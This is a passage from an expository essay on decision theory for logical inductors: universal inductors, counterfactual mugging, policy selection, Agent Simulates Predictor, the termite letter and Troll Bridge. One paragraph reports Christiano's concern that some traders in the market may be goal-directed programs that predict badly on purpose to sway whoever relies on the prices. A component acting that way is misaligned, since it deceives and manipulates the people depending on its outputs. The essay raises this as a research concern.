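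More computing power or experience won't correct this. The agent's prices are accurate, and its choice in each round is the better one given the bit it has seen. But before seeing the bit, it would choose to commit to taking $5 on a 0, so its way of deciding is not reflectively stable.

Similarly, in everyday life, a person who refuses to answer questions only when they have something to hide reveals by refusing that they are hiding something. It can therefore make sense to refuse even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal carries no information, although this causes some social friction. Poker players face the same problem when their betting could reveal whether their hand is strong or weak.

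An updateless agent with an ordinary Bayesian prior would choose the best policy in the table. The agent with the inductor has no such prior to go back to, because its prices do not come from conditioning a fixed prior on observations. The first day's prices may be nearly worthless, and later prices mix information about the predictor with information about the bits.

The previous day's prices would at least still put a random bit at 1/2, since no trader can calculate a coin toss in advance. But the price for a digit of pi may already reflect the answer, because a trader may have worked it out days before anyone announced it.

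### The market and the four requirements

Logical inductors are not updateless. An agent gets better probabilities from a logical inductor by running it for more days, during which the inductor takes in the announced theorems and whatever the traders have calculated.

Freezing the prices would not produce an updateless inductor either, because no fixed list of prices can meet the criterion. Consider a string of bits that the axioms do not determine. There are 2^m possibilities for its first m bits, and if their prices add up to $1, at least one costs no more than 2^−m dollars. A trader can spend $1 on that possibility and get at least 2^m shares. If the prices never change, it can sell the shares for $1 the next day and try again with a larger m. It never risks more than $1, and its best plausible outcome grows without limit, so it exploits the market. Proposed weaker criteria would ignore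 profits made only in worlds that have probability zero, which could allow fixed prices.

A designer could also limit the traders. The definition works with stricter notions of efficiency, and Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen note that these give inductors that run faster but are less capable. If no trader has time to calculate the digit, its price stays near 1/2 until the deductive process settles it. But traders with less time also miss other patterns, including ones the agent may need to compare its policies.

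Logical inductors do much better than the random-theory priors at learning the consequences of policies. Suppose Omega comes every day with a new digit, and consider the sentence "if the agent's policy is to pay and today's digit is 1, Omega's program pays out". The sentences for successive days are theorems that are easy to write down in sequence, so the market learns to price them near $1 without being given the rule. If the digits are too remote for any trader to calculate, their prices stay at 1/2. Until someone settles the digit, the prices therefore reflect how the payout depends on the policy and the digit, but not what the digit is, and an agent needs this combination to choose the paying policy. One weakness is that prices can stay wrong for actions the agent never takes, because bets that depend on those actions never pay out.

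Computations also inform the market's prices a great deal, since their results can enter through the deductive process and affect the prices of related sentences. In the limit, any sentence that the axioms don't refute has a positive price, so an agent can condition on it. The guaranteed minimum price is higher for sentences with shorter descriptions.

General statements remain uncertain, as they do under Demski's prior. For any computable f, the market becomes confident that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of the claim that no such proof exists at any length stays strictly between 0 and 1. The algorithm also has no procedure for choosing which computations to run, so an agent would have to add one.

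A short definition describes the market on every day, and an analyst can use the theorems to predict its eventual behaviour. Predicting a particular day is much harder, because it depends on the order of the traders and on what each has won or lost so far. The prices on any single day form a finite belief state, and an agent that kept one day's prices forever would have a small prior. But that prior would give probability 0 to every sentence the algorithm had not yet reached, so the agent could not condition on any of them.

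## Universal inductors: a market that is never shown a theorem

Logical facts affect a logical inductor's prices either because the deductive process announces them or because traders calculate them. *Universal Inductors* removes the announcements. In that post, Scott Garrabrant tried to make Wei Dai's updateless decision theory work for logical facts, and he thought a market without announcements would be a better framework for it.

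### A market over strings of bits

A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions, one for each day, over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Write Pₙ(σ) for the probability on day n that the string begins with the finite string σ. A single algorithm must compute Pₙ(σ) for every n and σ. The probabilities must also meet the logical induction criterion when each bit is treated as a separate basic sentence and the deductive process outputs nothing.

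To use this market for mathematics, an agent assigns a bit to each sentence. The bit for "1 + 1 = 2" starts out like any other, and strings in which it is 0 always remain plausible. If the agent conditions on a growing list of theorems of Peano arithmetic, its conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. Conditioning the same market on the theorems of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, gives a logical inductor for ZFC, hence the name "universal". Garrabrant states these facts without proof, but many of them resemble theorems about ordinary logical inductors.

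Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, so this works only if they have a positive probability of all being true together. If each axiom had an independent probability of 1/2, the first 100 would have a joint probability of 2^−100, and the whole list would have probability 0. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen prove that the limiting prices of a logical inductor give a positive joint probability to any consistent list of sentences that a program can print.

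The universal semimeasure, the prior in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, lacks this property. It gives positive weight to every sequence a program can print, and more weight to simpler ones. But its weight on the first k axioms of Peano arithmetic shrinks to zero as k grows. Otherwise, random sampling would have a positive chance of producing a complete theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. An agent that conditioned the semimeasure on more axioms every day would be dividing by ever smaller numbers, and its conditional probabilities could become badly inaccurate.

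For a while the unconditioned market looked like a prior that an agent could always go back to. The agent would choose its policy using a market that had been given no axioms, and condition on axioms and results only when it needed them. It could also ask about impossible values of a digit, because in the limit every finite combination of bits has positive probability, including "the first 1,000 axioms hold and the digit is 1" when the axioms imply that the digit is 0.

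### The same axioms on a later day

Benson-Tilsen uses a single question to show that the market learns logical facts anyway. Let PAₖ be an initial part of Peano arithmetic, with k around 1,000, which is enough to define pi, exponentials and the numbers 10 and 100. The agent conditions the market on PAₖ and asks for the 10^100th binary digit of pi.

On day 10, the probability that the digit is 0 is about 50% at best, because no trader has had time to calculate it. On day 10^100, the probability is close to 0 or 1, depending on the actual digit. The agent conditioned on the same axioms both times. The axioms only specify which digit the question is about, and the answer comes from traders that calculated it in the meantime.

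If the digit is 0, an agent that consults the market on day 10 will favour paying Omega, and one that consults it on day 10^100 will refuse. Running the market longer is the only way to get more precise probabilities from it, so the updatelessness requirement forbids this change.

Conditioning the later market on a 1 doesn't recover the earlier beliefs either. According to Benson-Tilsen, the answer is no longer reasonable, just as with an ordinary logical inductor.

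### Following pi and departing from it

Garrabrant found a second fault, which doesn't depend on the axioms. A short program can print the digits of pi forever. A program that prints the digits of pi for a long time and then switches to other digits must also specify where to switch, so it is longer. A universal inductor favours simple sequences, so it expects a string that begins like pi to continue like pi.

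A typical position near one million takes about 20 bits to write down, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. A simplicity prior halves a sequence's weight for each additional bit needed to describe it. Constants aside, a sequence that departs from pi at such a position gets about a millionth of pi's weight.

The figure is a rough guide to scale, not a proven result about universal inductors. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen prove only a lower bound. If the shortest description of a sentence has ℓ bits and the axioms don't refute it, its limiting probability is at least C × 2^−ℓ for some fixed positive C. The actual probability may be much higher.

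But a simple counting argument supports the same conclusion. A sequence can first depart from pi at only one position, so the probabilities of first departing at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to at most 1. Over the first million positions, they average at most one millionth. These probabilities must eventually approach zero, while the full sequence of pi has a fixed positive probability.

Suppose the market gives pi a weight of 2^−20 and treats nearly all other strings as fair coin tosses. The chance that 20 tosses match the first 20 binary digits of pi is also 2^−20. After 20 matching digits, the market gives even odds to pi and coincidence, so it assigns probability 0.75 to the next digit agreeing with pi. After 30 matching digits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of pi, and that probability is above 0.999.

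In the mugging, refusing becomes the better policy once the odds that the digit is 1 fall below 1 to 100, and a penalty of seven bits, or a factor of 128, is enough to do that. Even if an agent withheld arithmetic from the market to stay uncertain about a digit, the market would still recognise pi from its opening digits.

### Which theory, and which output

Garrabrant's argument came with a failed design for an updateless agent. The agent has a deductive process, which produces logical facts, and a decision process, which chooses a policy for responding to them. For every policy π, the decision process takes the strings in which it outputs π and calculates the expected utility over them:

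Eₙ[U | the decision process outputs π]

It picks the policy with the highest expected value, and the agent applies that policy to whatever the deductive process has found. The expectations come from the universal inductor, which may already have the digits of pi in its probabilities, so the choice may not be updateless even though the deductive process's findings enter only afterward.

According to Garrabrant, a universal inductor models uncertainty about which theory or model one is in, and the design wrongly substitutes this for uncertainty about what computations output. An agent may be unsure whether to accept the axiom of choice, and an unconditioned market can leave both possibilities open while the agent chooses its policy. But every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic gives a digit of pi the same value, so leaving the choice of theory open doesn't make the digit uncertain.

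Garrabrant therefore uses the term "logical updatelessness" only for updatelessness about computations, and regards updatelessness about theories as mostly a distraction. He says the same of early research on distributions over complete theories, which would include Demski's random-theory prior. One reader defended that research as a source of analogies, since asking what a halting oracle would output may help with asking what a very long computation will output. The reader agreed, though, that it was eventually time to move on.

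### Appel's universal inductor in the mugging

Alex Appel's *Doubts about Updatelessness*, largely a write-up of a discussion with Demski, asks whether the market's ability to predict pi is a fault. In Appel's version of the mugging, Omega pays $2 if a distant digit of pi is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if the digit had been 0. The agent uses the limit of a universal inductor, conditioned on a long run of pi's opening digits.

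Suppose this gives the true value of the distant digit a probability of 0.999. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 2 × 0.999 − 0.001, or about $2, so the agent adopts it. If the digit is 0, paying is worth 2 × 0.001 − 0.999, or about −$1, so the agent refuses. The agent wins the prize when it is real and pays nothing for the sake of a world that doesn't exist. Appel calls this the best outcome.

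A reader objected that this misses the point of the puzzle, which is about digits the agent can't work out in advance. The objection is right about any particular day, because the market can't predict a digit that is too remote for the traders to compute by then, however simple pi is. Appel's calculation uses the limiting distribution, which no agent ever has.

The agent also wins only if Omega's imagined version of it still believes that the digit is 1. That version would presumably calculate a 0, since its mathematics is supposed to be different. Appel answers that a universal inductor is very hard to fool. Some traders compute pi by familiar methods, some by methods nobody has discovered, and some on encrypted data. Others check their own working and report an error if anyone has changed a bit. Traders can also encode digits in the price of an obscure sentence for other traders to read.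 To change one digit consistently, Omega would have to change everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics.

Omega could instead alter only the calculations it recognises. The result then depends on how the traders compute the digit, just as the two inductors earned different rewards because their inner workings differed. An agent that knew the digit and Omega's method could rewrite itself to pay exactly when its beliefs looked tampered with. This works if Omega simulates the rewritten agent, but fails if Omega reasons that an agent in a world where the digit is 0 would have foreseen the loss and rewritten itself to refuse.

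Appel concludes that the problem is unfair because Omega is in effect tampering with the agent's prior. Similarly, someone might base a decision on what you would do if you believed the moon was about to hit the Earth, and you probably couldn't control what that version of you does. An agent can still handle hard cases by choosing a policy early or by rewriting itself. But Appel sees no principled general solution, since worlds with different mathematics don't exist.

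A commenter's version of the game weakens this conclusion because nobody has to imagine different mathematics. No one can learn anything about whether the 10^10th digit of pi is odd or even with 10^5 steps of computation, but anyone can with 10^100. On the early date, Omega sets p to its probability that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd. On the later date, if the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1.

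An agent that is certain to pay averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50, and one that is certain to refuse gets nothing. An agent that updates will refuse once it sees that the digit is odd, and Omega can predict this on the early date without altering anyone's calculation. So the earlier agent still has a reason to bind the later one. Appel's complaint applies to Omega's surgery, but the earlier and later agents still conflict without that surgery.

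### When it pays to look first

Appel also argues that an agent should learn a great deal before it chooses its policy. Suppose an agent can look at a helper bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and agrees with Omega's bit 75% of the time. The stakes are again $2 and $1. An agent that always pays, without looking, averages

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50

An agent that looks, and pays only when the helper bit is 1, averages

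0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625

Looking is better here if Omega keeps the helper bit at its actual value when it imagines the other outcome. If Omega instead always sets the helper bit to 0 when it imagines a 0, it concludes that the second agent refuses, so Omega never pays. The agent still loses $1 whenever the helper bit is 1 and Omega's bit is 0, which happens one time in eight. Its average falls to −$0.125, so it should have chosen its policy before looking.

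In general, information never hurts an agent if the information stays the same in the counterfactual that Omega considers, because the agent can always choose the policy it would have chosen without it. Appel proves this for ordinary probability distributions and notes that the proof doesn't quite cover logical inductors. He thinks the result suggests that logical updatelessness has more to do with controlling a predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

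To follow the rule, an agent must separate the facts Omega holds fixed from the ones it varies. A universal inductor gives it no way to do this, because the inductor's traders may calculate the varied digit at the same time as everything else.

### Universal inductors as thin priors

The daily distributions change as the traders calculate, so they are not updateless. The limiting distribution never changes, but no algorithm can compute it. Suppose an algorithm could. A program could then use it to build a string one bit at a time, each time choosing a bit whose probability given the earlier bits is below 0.6. The probability of the first m bits would be below 0.6^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. But the limit gives a positive probability to any string that a program can print, which is a contradiction. So an agent can only approximate the limit, by running the market for more days.

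A designer can protect particular digits, for example by adding a trader with a far larger budget than the others. This trader buys whenever certain prices are below chosen targets and sells whenever they are above. The market is still a universal inductor. If the targets are 0.1 for "PAₖ holds and the digit is 1", 0.1 for "PAₖ holds and the digit is 0", and 0.8 for "PAₖ fails", then in the limit the digit has probability 0.1 / 0.2 = 1/2 given PAₖ, whatever the other traders calculate. But the designer must choose a finite list of protected digits and conditions in advance.

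Universal inductors learn the consequences of policies much as ordinary logical inductors do, and they have the same drawback. Before any conditioning, "Omega's program pays out" is a bit with no stated connection to the agent's policy. The agent can condition on axioms and give the traders time to find the connection, but this also gives them time to find the digit. Benson-Tilsen's scheme for training traders to predict each action's consequences also uses a universal inductor. It covers an agent that takes a single action and observes nothing, so it doesn't yet compare policies.

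The construction is best at learning from computations. In the limit, an agent can condition on any finite, propositionally consistent set of results, and the traders extend what it learns to related sentences.

It is thin rather than small, since one definition covers every day, but the definition tells an analyst little about particular beliefs. The method of targets shows that universal inductors can have almost any limiting answers to a finite list of questions. Garrabrant also left open whether the limits P∞ and P′∞ of two universal inductors always stay within a constant factor of each other, so that

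P′∞(σ) > ε × P∞(σ)

for some positive ε and every finite string σ. If they don't, there are strings to which one inductor gives a million times the probability that the other does, and others where the ratio is a billion.

In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's post, Christiano also worried that some traders may be programs that pursue goals and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. He therefore would not fully trust a market's prices on any finite day, even after it had run long enough for them to reflect every logical fact its users know. He sees the hidden updating as a general problem for prediction and would rather study it there than in decision theory.

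## Choosing a policy with a market stopped early

A logical inductor's price for a far digit of pi stays near 1/2 until some trader has had time to calculate the digit. An agent could therefore choose its policy before then, and keep running the market to learn everything else it needs. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) turns this idea into a procedure. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a program. It then runs the inductor for much longer, feeds the later prices to the program, and does whatever the program outputs. Demski called the method a "dirty trick", though he knew of no other trick that solved as many problems at once.

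### The five-and-ten problem

To choose well, an agent needs sensible expectations about options it doesn't take, and a logical inductor doesn't guarantee them. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 in each round. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its payoff given each action, then picks the action with the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 forever.

In such an inductor, one trader starts with most of the money. It places conditional bets that keep the expected payoff at about $5 if the agent takes the $5 and about $0 if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $10 are never tested, because the agent only takes the $5, and the trader was right about that.

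A conditional bet is a combination of ordinary shares. To bet that taking the $10 brings nothing, the trader sells a share of "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" and spends the proceeds on part of a share of "the agent takes the $10". When the agent takes the $5, both sentences are false and the shares are worthless, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet in the next round. No other trader has enough money to correct the price.

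The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes any action whose price has fallen below some small ε, whatever payoff it expects. If ε is 1%, the agent takes the $10 in at least about 1% of rounds. The rich trader loses money each time and eventually can no longer hold the price down. The agent then takes the $10 in all but about 1% of rounds.

An agent that explores over many decisions will sometimes deliberately do something disastrous. Exploration also gives misleading evidence when the payoff depends on a prediction. In the hidden-bit game without the hidden bit, the agent gets a large bonus if it is expected to take the $5. A random exploratory choice doesn't change the prediction, so taking the $10 looks $5 better in every round. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and loses the bonus.

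In an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*, Demski argues that this failure occurs because the agent learns from exploration what happens when it acts unpredictably, while the payoff in these games depends on what it predictably does. He proposes that the agent try out whole policies instead of single acts, and that it draw them in a way that an early market can't predict but a later one can. A predictor that runs for longer can then work out which policy the agent has drawn and respond to it, so the agent learns how others treat that policy.

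A policy can be more than a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One policy Demski considers, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly above the market's price for the other player cooperating. This rewards the other player for cooperating, but a shrewd one might hold out for an even more generous policy.

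### The selection rule

Let n be the full running time and f(n) a much shorter one, such as the logarithm of n. Let Πₙ be a finite list of policies, each of them a program that reads the prices Pₙ and outputs an action. Writing m for f(n), the agent follows three rules:

best(n) = the policy π in Πₙ with the highest Eₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = π]

policy(n) = a random member of Πₙ when exploring, and best(n) otherwise

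A(n) = the output of policy(n) on the prices Pₙ

Here U(x) is the agent's utility in decision problem x, and A(n) is its action in problem n. The first rule uses an unknown x because n may be so large that the early market has no prices yet for sentences that mention n. The agent instead estimates how well each policy does in a problem whose early stage ends at m. This loses little, because the program the agent chooses can look at the real n later.

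The agent must explore at times the early market can't predict. One way to arrange this is to have the agent explore whenever a certain sentence is true, and to use a sentence that is true exactly when its own price at time m is below 1 cent. In a long series of such sentences, prices settle near 1 cent and about one in a hundred is true, just as prices settle near 50 cents for the self-referring sentences with that threshold. Anyone who can run the market up to time m can check whether the sentence is true.

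The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best policy. If it grows too fast, the agent will tend to pick policies that it has merely overestimated. Suppose every policy on the list is really worth $50, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $10. With ten policies, the highest estimate is about $65 on average, and with a thousand it is about $82.

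Traders can correct this bias if they have time to go through the list. Suppose the chosen policy is usually worth δ less than its estimate. A trader can't tell which policy the agent will pick, but it can find every policy whose estimate is within some distance smaller than δ of the highest, and bet that each is overestimated. It then makes money whichever of them the agent picks, and its bets lower the estimates. Demski concludes that the list must grow slowly enough for a trader to do this within its time limit. He thinks a suitable rate very probably exists but didn't work it out.

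The agent then avoids the five-and-ten problem. It sometimes explores the policy "take the $10", so a trader that misprices that policy loses money, and the agent comes to choose it.

### The mugging with an easy digit and a hard one

Suppose f(n) is the square root of n, and the agent can run its market for n = 1,000,000 steps. It therefore chooses its policy after 1,000 steps. For simplicity, assume that the prices after k steps reflect every calculation that takes fewer than k steps and none that takes more.

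Omega first makes its offer about a binary digit of pi that takes 100,000 steps to calculate. After 1,000 steps, the price of "the digit is 1" is still about 50 cents. If the early prices also reflect how Omega responds to policies, "pay if asked" has an expected value of $4,950, and the agent selects it. By step 1,000,000, the market prices show that the digit is 0. The program receives this information and still pays the $100.

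If the digit takes only 500 steps to compute, the early market's prices already reflect it. The policy of paying is then worth −$100 when the agent chooses, so the agent refuses.

The same agent can also win a straight bet on the harder digit. One policy on its list is to name whichever value has the higher price in Pₙ. The early market's prices imply that the later prices are reliable, so the agent selects that policy at step 1,000 and names the digit correctly. This combination was the goal in the 2013 workshop notes.

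A slower-growing f would make the agent pay on easier digits too. If the agent chose its policy after 100 steps, it would pay on the digit that takes 500. But the market would have had less time to learn what Omega does or rule out absurd possibilities. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, since an agent that wants to pay on easy digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

A commenter, Stuart Armstrong, asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide at once how to handle them. Demski replied that the first prices aren't good enough to recognise a mugging. He also doubts that information divides neatly into what an agent should ignore and what it should use. Policy selection doesn't require such a division, because the agent chooses how to respond to each thing it might learn.

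### A predictor with less computing time

Extra thinking can cost an agent money even without an impossible digit. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has so much more computing time than the predictor that it can rerun the predictor's whole calculation.

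The agent then knows what the closed box contains. Whether that is $1 million or nothing, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee, by general reasoning about the agent, that it will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, when a less powerful agent might have gotten $1 million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits Gary Drescher with the puzzle and Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model, in which agent and predictor both search for proofs. The agent searches in Peano arithmetic, first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then for proofs of lower payoffs. The predictor searches in ZFC, up to a maximum length. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best the agent can prove is that taking both yields $1,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either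 case. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

The outcome changes if the agent and the predictor swap proof systems. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can trust a predictor that reasons in Peano arithmetic. The agent proves that taking one box yields the million, so it takes one box. The agent in the first case had no proof that its predictor's system was even consistent, so it was arguably right to take both boxes.

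Policy selection succeeds in this problem if the predictor's running time falls between the agent's two stages. Suppose the agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps, the predictor runs for 50,000, and the agent runs on to 1,000,000. The predictor then has time to recompute the agent's choice of policy. At step 1,000 the agent's prices don't yet reflect what the prediction is, but they can reflect that it will match the policy. "Take one box" is then worth $1,000,000 and "take both" is worth $1,000. By step 1,000,000 the agent knows that the closed box is full, but it still follows its policy and takes only that box.

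The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, then taking one box just over 95% of the time is worth about $1,000,050, slightly more than always taking one box. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, always taking one box is best.

Nesov had suggested earlier that the agent decide quickly, using a small part of its resources, so that the predictor could follow its reasoning. Policy selection makes this suggestion precise for logical inductors, but there is no obvious equivalent for proof-based agents. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, a proof-based agent would need to stop early enough that the predictor can prove what the agent will do, but late enough that the agent can prove the predictor is reliable. The comment argues that these conditions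 probably never hold together, because of the limits on what a system can prove about its own soundness. A logical inductor doesn't need to prove that the predictor is reliable, since it can come to trust a stronger system from that system's record.

In another case, a designer inspects the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers planting to never existing. Policy selection leads it to plant them if the prices at step f(n) leave open whether the designer ran it. But the deductive process may contain axioms about the agent, or its sense data. The agent then has to choose a policy before the market can use this information to infer that the agent exists, which may be too early for the prices to be sensible.

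### The termite letter

Policy selection estimates the value of a policy by conditioning on it, and evidential decision theory does the same with single acts. A puzzle known as XOR blackmail shows why it matters whether the agent conditions before or after it gets the news. *Termite dilemma* describes a predictor, greedy but perfectly honest, that writes to the owner of a building. According to the letter, exactly one of two things is true: the owner will pay $1,000, or the building already has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to deal with. ("XOR" is a programmer's term for "one or the other but not both".)

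An evidential agent that reads the letter pays, because given the letter, paying means that there are no termites and refusing means that there are. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out that this agent pays even if it already knows that it will. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't remove termites that are already there.

We can see the cost of paying by comparing policies before any letter arrives. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. An owner who would pay gets the letter only when the house has no termites, while an owner who would refuse gets it only when the house has them.

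| Policy | Expected payment to the predictor | Expected cost of termites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when the letter comes | 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 | $10,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse when the letter comes | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The chance of termites is the same under both policies, so paying only affects whether the letter comes. To set this up for a logical inductor, Demski has the predictor run a copy of the agent that sees the letter whether or not the predictor sends it. At time f(n) no letter has come, so conditioning on a policy doesn't change the probability of termites. The agent can therefore reason evidentially at that point without harm, and it learns to refuse.

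### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on Sam Eisenstat's puzzle no matter how early the agent chooses its policy. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In Demski's version, the bad reason is exploration. The agent gets 5 for staying away, 10 for crossing as its chosen policy, and 0 for crossing to explore.

An agent that starts pessimistic may never learn to cross, because it crosses only when exploring and every such crossing ends badly. But Demski sketches a proof that an agent that starts optimistic also eventually stops crossing.

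The proof relies on Löb's theorem. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", the theorem implies that it can prove X itself. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses in round n, its utility is 0". The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose the deductive process has found a proof of X by time f(n), and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if its best policy prescribes it or if it is exploring.
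3. Given a proof of X, the early prices put the value of crossing near 0 and that of staying away near 5. If n is large enough for these prices to be roughly consistent, the best policy is to stay away.
4. So the agent must be exploring, the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is 0.
5. Hence, if X has a proof by time f(n), X is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof.

Once the deductive process finds this proof, the agent avoids the bridge except when it explores. X is then true in every round, since the agent crosses only when the troll will blow up the bridge. But crossing by choice would have been worth 10.

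In the mugging, a slow-growing f can let the agent choose its policy before it can calculate the digit, provided the digits get harder to calculate as n grows. But the proof about the bridge is much the same in every round, so any f that keeps growing eventually allows enough time to find it. If the proof takes ten million steps to find, the agent finds it at n = 10^14 when f is the square root of n, and at n = 2^10,000,000, a number with about three million digits, when f is the base-2 logarithm. The agent could avoid the proof forever only if f stopped growing, and then the early prices would stop improving too.

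*Troll Bridge*, a later post by Demski, describes this for a logical-inductor agent that picks acts directly. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting the reward and apparently learning that the bridge is sound, then stop when it finds the proof. In a related version for an agent with perfect logical knowledge, the penalty for an explosion may be as small as a millionth of a unit and the agent still won't cross, because it is certain the bridge would explode and doesn't weigh the risk. An agent that learns from rewards without reasoning about proofs can keep crossing if it expects enough from the bridge at the start.

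A commenter finds the reasoning sane, at least for an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good. That proof would require the agent to prove its own consistency, which a system like Peano arithmetic can do only if it is inconsistent. Demski replies that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before judging it insane. Otherwise the player could reject a good move as a sign of madness when it is a sign of madness only because the player always rejects it.

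Christiano doubted that the proof works for policy selection and suggested checking the case where a trader with 90% of the initial money bets to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears, that trader immediately goes broke. He conceded that the argument might fail if prices move quickly towards $1 instead of jumping there, and that someone should check it more carefully. Step 3 can fail in a variant of logical induction that limits how many bets each trader may place. The price of X can then stay low even after X is proved, in which case the Löb argument fails and the agent crosses.

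For ordinary inductors, the difficulty goes back to the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that doesn't explore may never find out that the $10 is better. But exploration gives the agent two ways of crossing a bridge, and a troll can punish one of them. According to *Troll Bridge*, dropping safeguards such as exploration would expose agents to the more common kind of error, and agents may simply have to remain vulnerable to the troll.

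### When to stop the market

A more practical weakness is that the method doesn't determine f. The agent should choose its policy after the prices have become sensible but before they reflect information it would do better to ignore, and there may be no such moment. Suppose the digit takes 500 steps to calculate, and the prices take 800 steps to reflect how Omega's payments depend on the agent's policy. At step 400 the agent has no reason to prefer paying, and by step 900 the prices also reflect the digit, which gives the agent a reason to refuse.

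The right time to stop the market also depends on the problem. An agent that stops it at step 1,000 handles a predictor that runs for 50,000 steps. If the predictor runs for only 200 steps, the prices already reflect its prediction when the agent chooses its policy, so the agent will take both boxes.

Demski's results describe what the agent does in the limit, and with a small f the agent takes longer to approach that limit. If the market needs 1,000,000 steps to give good prices for some kind of problem, an agent with the square-root rule needs 10^12 steps before it chooses well. The guarantees in *Logical Induction* give no bound on how many steps the market needs, so there is no general way to tell whether 1,000 are enough.

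In a comment, Richard Ngo asked why the agent shouldn't use a still earlier market. It would run the inductor to f(f(n)), use those prices to decide how to use the prices at f(n), and then use the f(n) prices to decide how to act on the prices at n. In the example with square roots, the first stage would end after about 32 steps. The 32-step market would not have calculated the 500-step digit, so the agent could commit to paying on it. But the agent would know even less about Omega after 32 steps than after 1,000.

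Demski preferred to find a way to respect human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent that ignores too much might hand control to beings that, as far as we can tell, don't exist. If it ignores too little, it might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the same questions, replied that extra stages do help in particular cases. They protect better against learning the wrong thing, but they also give more influence to a very early, unreliable market. Soto thinks both dangers depend on how much information the prices reflect. Prices are chaotic when they reflect too little, and they spoil the policy choice when they reflect too much. He argues that no general rule can find the right amount. Unless one starts with the right prior by luck, one would need to know in advance which information to use, and working that out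 already means taking in information. Soto agrees with Demski that one has to look at human priors and the kind of world we live in.

Soto argues convincingly that no rule would work in every possible environment. The argument leaves open whether some f does well in the environments an agent is likely to meet. Demski had asked whether we can say anything formal about where the best stopping point is.

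Demski returned to early beliefs in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. The post is mainly about several agents that all try to choose their policies first, but Demski also considers whether one agent could choose its own stopping time. Policies are programs, so an early market can select the program "think longer, then choose". An agent that did this at the right moments would not need a well-chosen f.

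But the early beliefs would have to be good enough to keep the agent from choosing too soon. At the least, they would have to reflect how poor they are, and logical induction gives essentially no guarantee even of that. If the 1,000-step prices overvalue some reckless policy, they may also undervalue waiting, and the agent commits before the market can correct either mistake. Demski writes that early beliefs would ideally already contain every possibility that later calculations might reveal, so that a policy chosen early would respond properly to each. He names thin priors as one way to think about this ideal and says that nothing like it has been found.

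### Policy selection and the four requirements

Policy selection is updateless about some facts within a single decision, because once the agent has chosen its program at step 1,000, no later calculation can change the choice. But an agent with more computing time also chooses later, so the instability returns. With 10,000 steps, the agent chooses after 100 under the square-root rule, and pays on the digit that takes 500 steps to calculate. With 1,000,000 steps, it chooses after 1,000, when it has already calculated the digit, and refuses. If the agent expects to get a faster computer before Omega arrives, it has a reason to bind its later self, as in the original mugging.

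The agent could choose a single policy for a whole series of decisions. Demski thinks it likely that such an agent would have no reason to switch to another policy of similar speed, because its current policy could consult the market about what the other one would do and then do that. He is less satisfied that, in exchange for this stability, the agent can no longer think about which policy to use.

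The method learns the consequences of policies much better than an inductor that picks single acts, because the agent tries policies out where predictors can see them. Troll Bridge is a clear exception. Demski also gives up on finding one correct account of what would follow from each policy. A decision problem looks different at 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps, and he sees nothing that marks any of these views as correct, although some have most of the properties we would want.

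An agent that selects policies can learn a lot from computations, because its program receives every price in the later market. In practice, though, the early market can evaluate only policies that depend on a few of those prices. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that a small number of key beliefs may be enough, but leaves open how to choose them.

The early prices are a small prior, and Demski's method doesn't provide the understanding that Benson-Tilsen would want before accepting one. The policies can be any programs, though Demski would have liked them to have some structure that people could read. He expects most useful policies to be short and to rely on the later market's prices, but the selection rule also allows the early market to choose a long, obscure program that ignores those prices.

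## Choosing one program and handing over to it

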